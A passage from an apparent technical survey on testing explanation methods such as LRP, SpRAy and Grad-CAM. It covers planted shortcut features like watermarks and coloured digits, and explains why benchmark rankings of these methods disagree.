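Researchers can also plant a misleading feature and check whether an explanation reveals it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), a network had to tell smiling faces from others. Every photograph had a watermark in the corner, and it was usually bolder when the face was smiling.

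LRP heatmaps of selected photographs highlighted the watermark as evidence for "smiling". In one picture of a person who wasn't smiling, the heatmap marked the mouth as evidence for the correct class and a bold watermark as evidence against it. These examples are useful, but a few selected pictures can't establish how often LRP finds such shortcuts.

A region test works less well when the shortcut and the real evidence occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender also describe handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. A network can recognise a red zero by its colour or its shape, but both lie on the digit, so either explanation would count as correct under a mask.

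SpRAy groups similar heatmaps across many pictures. For the zeros, it separated the ones the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. It worked less well with more complex features and when very few pictures lacked the shortcut. One advantage of LRP is that relevance in deeper layers can sometimes separate features that overlap in the picture.

### Whether the rankings agree

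The tests agree on only a few points. Gradient times input was near the bottom on CLEVR-XAI and near chance on GPT-2, although it was almost perfect on addition and subtraction. Uniform LRP-ε also did badly on CLEVR-XAI, as expected, since it is closely related to gradient times input. But AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which use LRP-ε for weighted sums, did well on language models, so a rule that fails on one kind of network may work on another.

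Even for images, the best LRP set-up varies. In the localisation test by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, composites clearly beat α = 1 on pictures with several kinds of object, but they had no advantage on CLEVR-XAI. A likely reason is that the Relation Network receives a question that identifies the relevant object, while an ordinary classifier processes all the objects regardless of which class is being explained.

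Grad-CAM's rank also changes. It was last or nearly last on CLEVR-XAI, but Hesse and colleagues found that it seemed to work better on convolutional networks than on transformers. Its coarse map also matters less when the object is large. The plain gradient also did better on large CLEVR-XAI objects, where its mass accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.82, slightly ahead of integrated gradients.

Tests without a known region can rank methods in the opposite order. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues and guided backpropagation failed them, but guided backpropagation did far better than Grad-CAM on CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues suspect that changing the network's weights takes the randomisation tests too far from the actual prediction. Both results can be right, though, because a heatmap can fall on the right object without depending much on the weights that produced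 the answer.

The results for removal methods are too few to establish a ranking. In the bird test, even the order of RISE and gradient times input changed from one network to another. RISE and LIME also hide many regions at once, in random combinations, so they can detect some redundant features that PDA misses when it removes one patch at a time. Their results therefore don't reliably indicate how well PDA would do.
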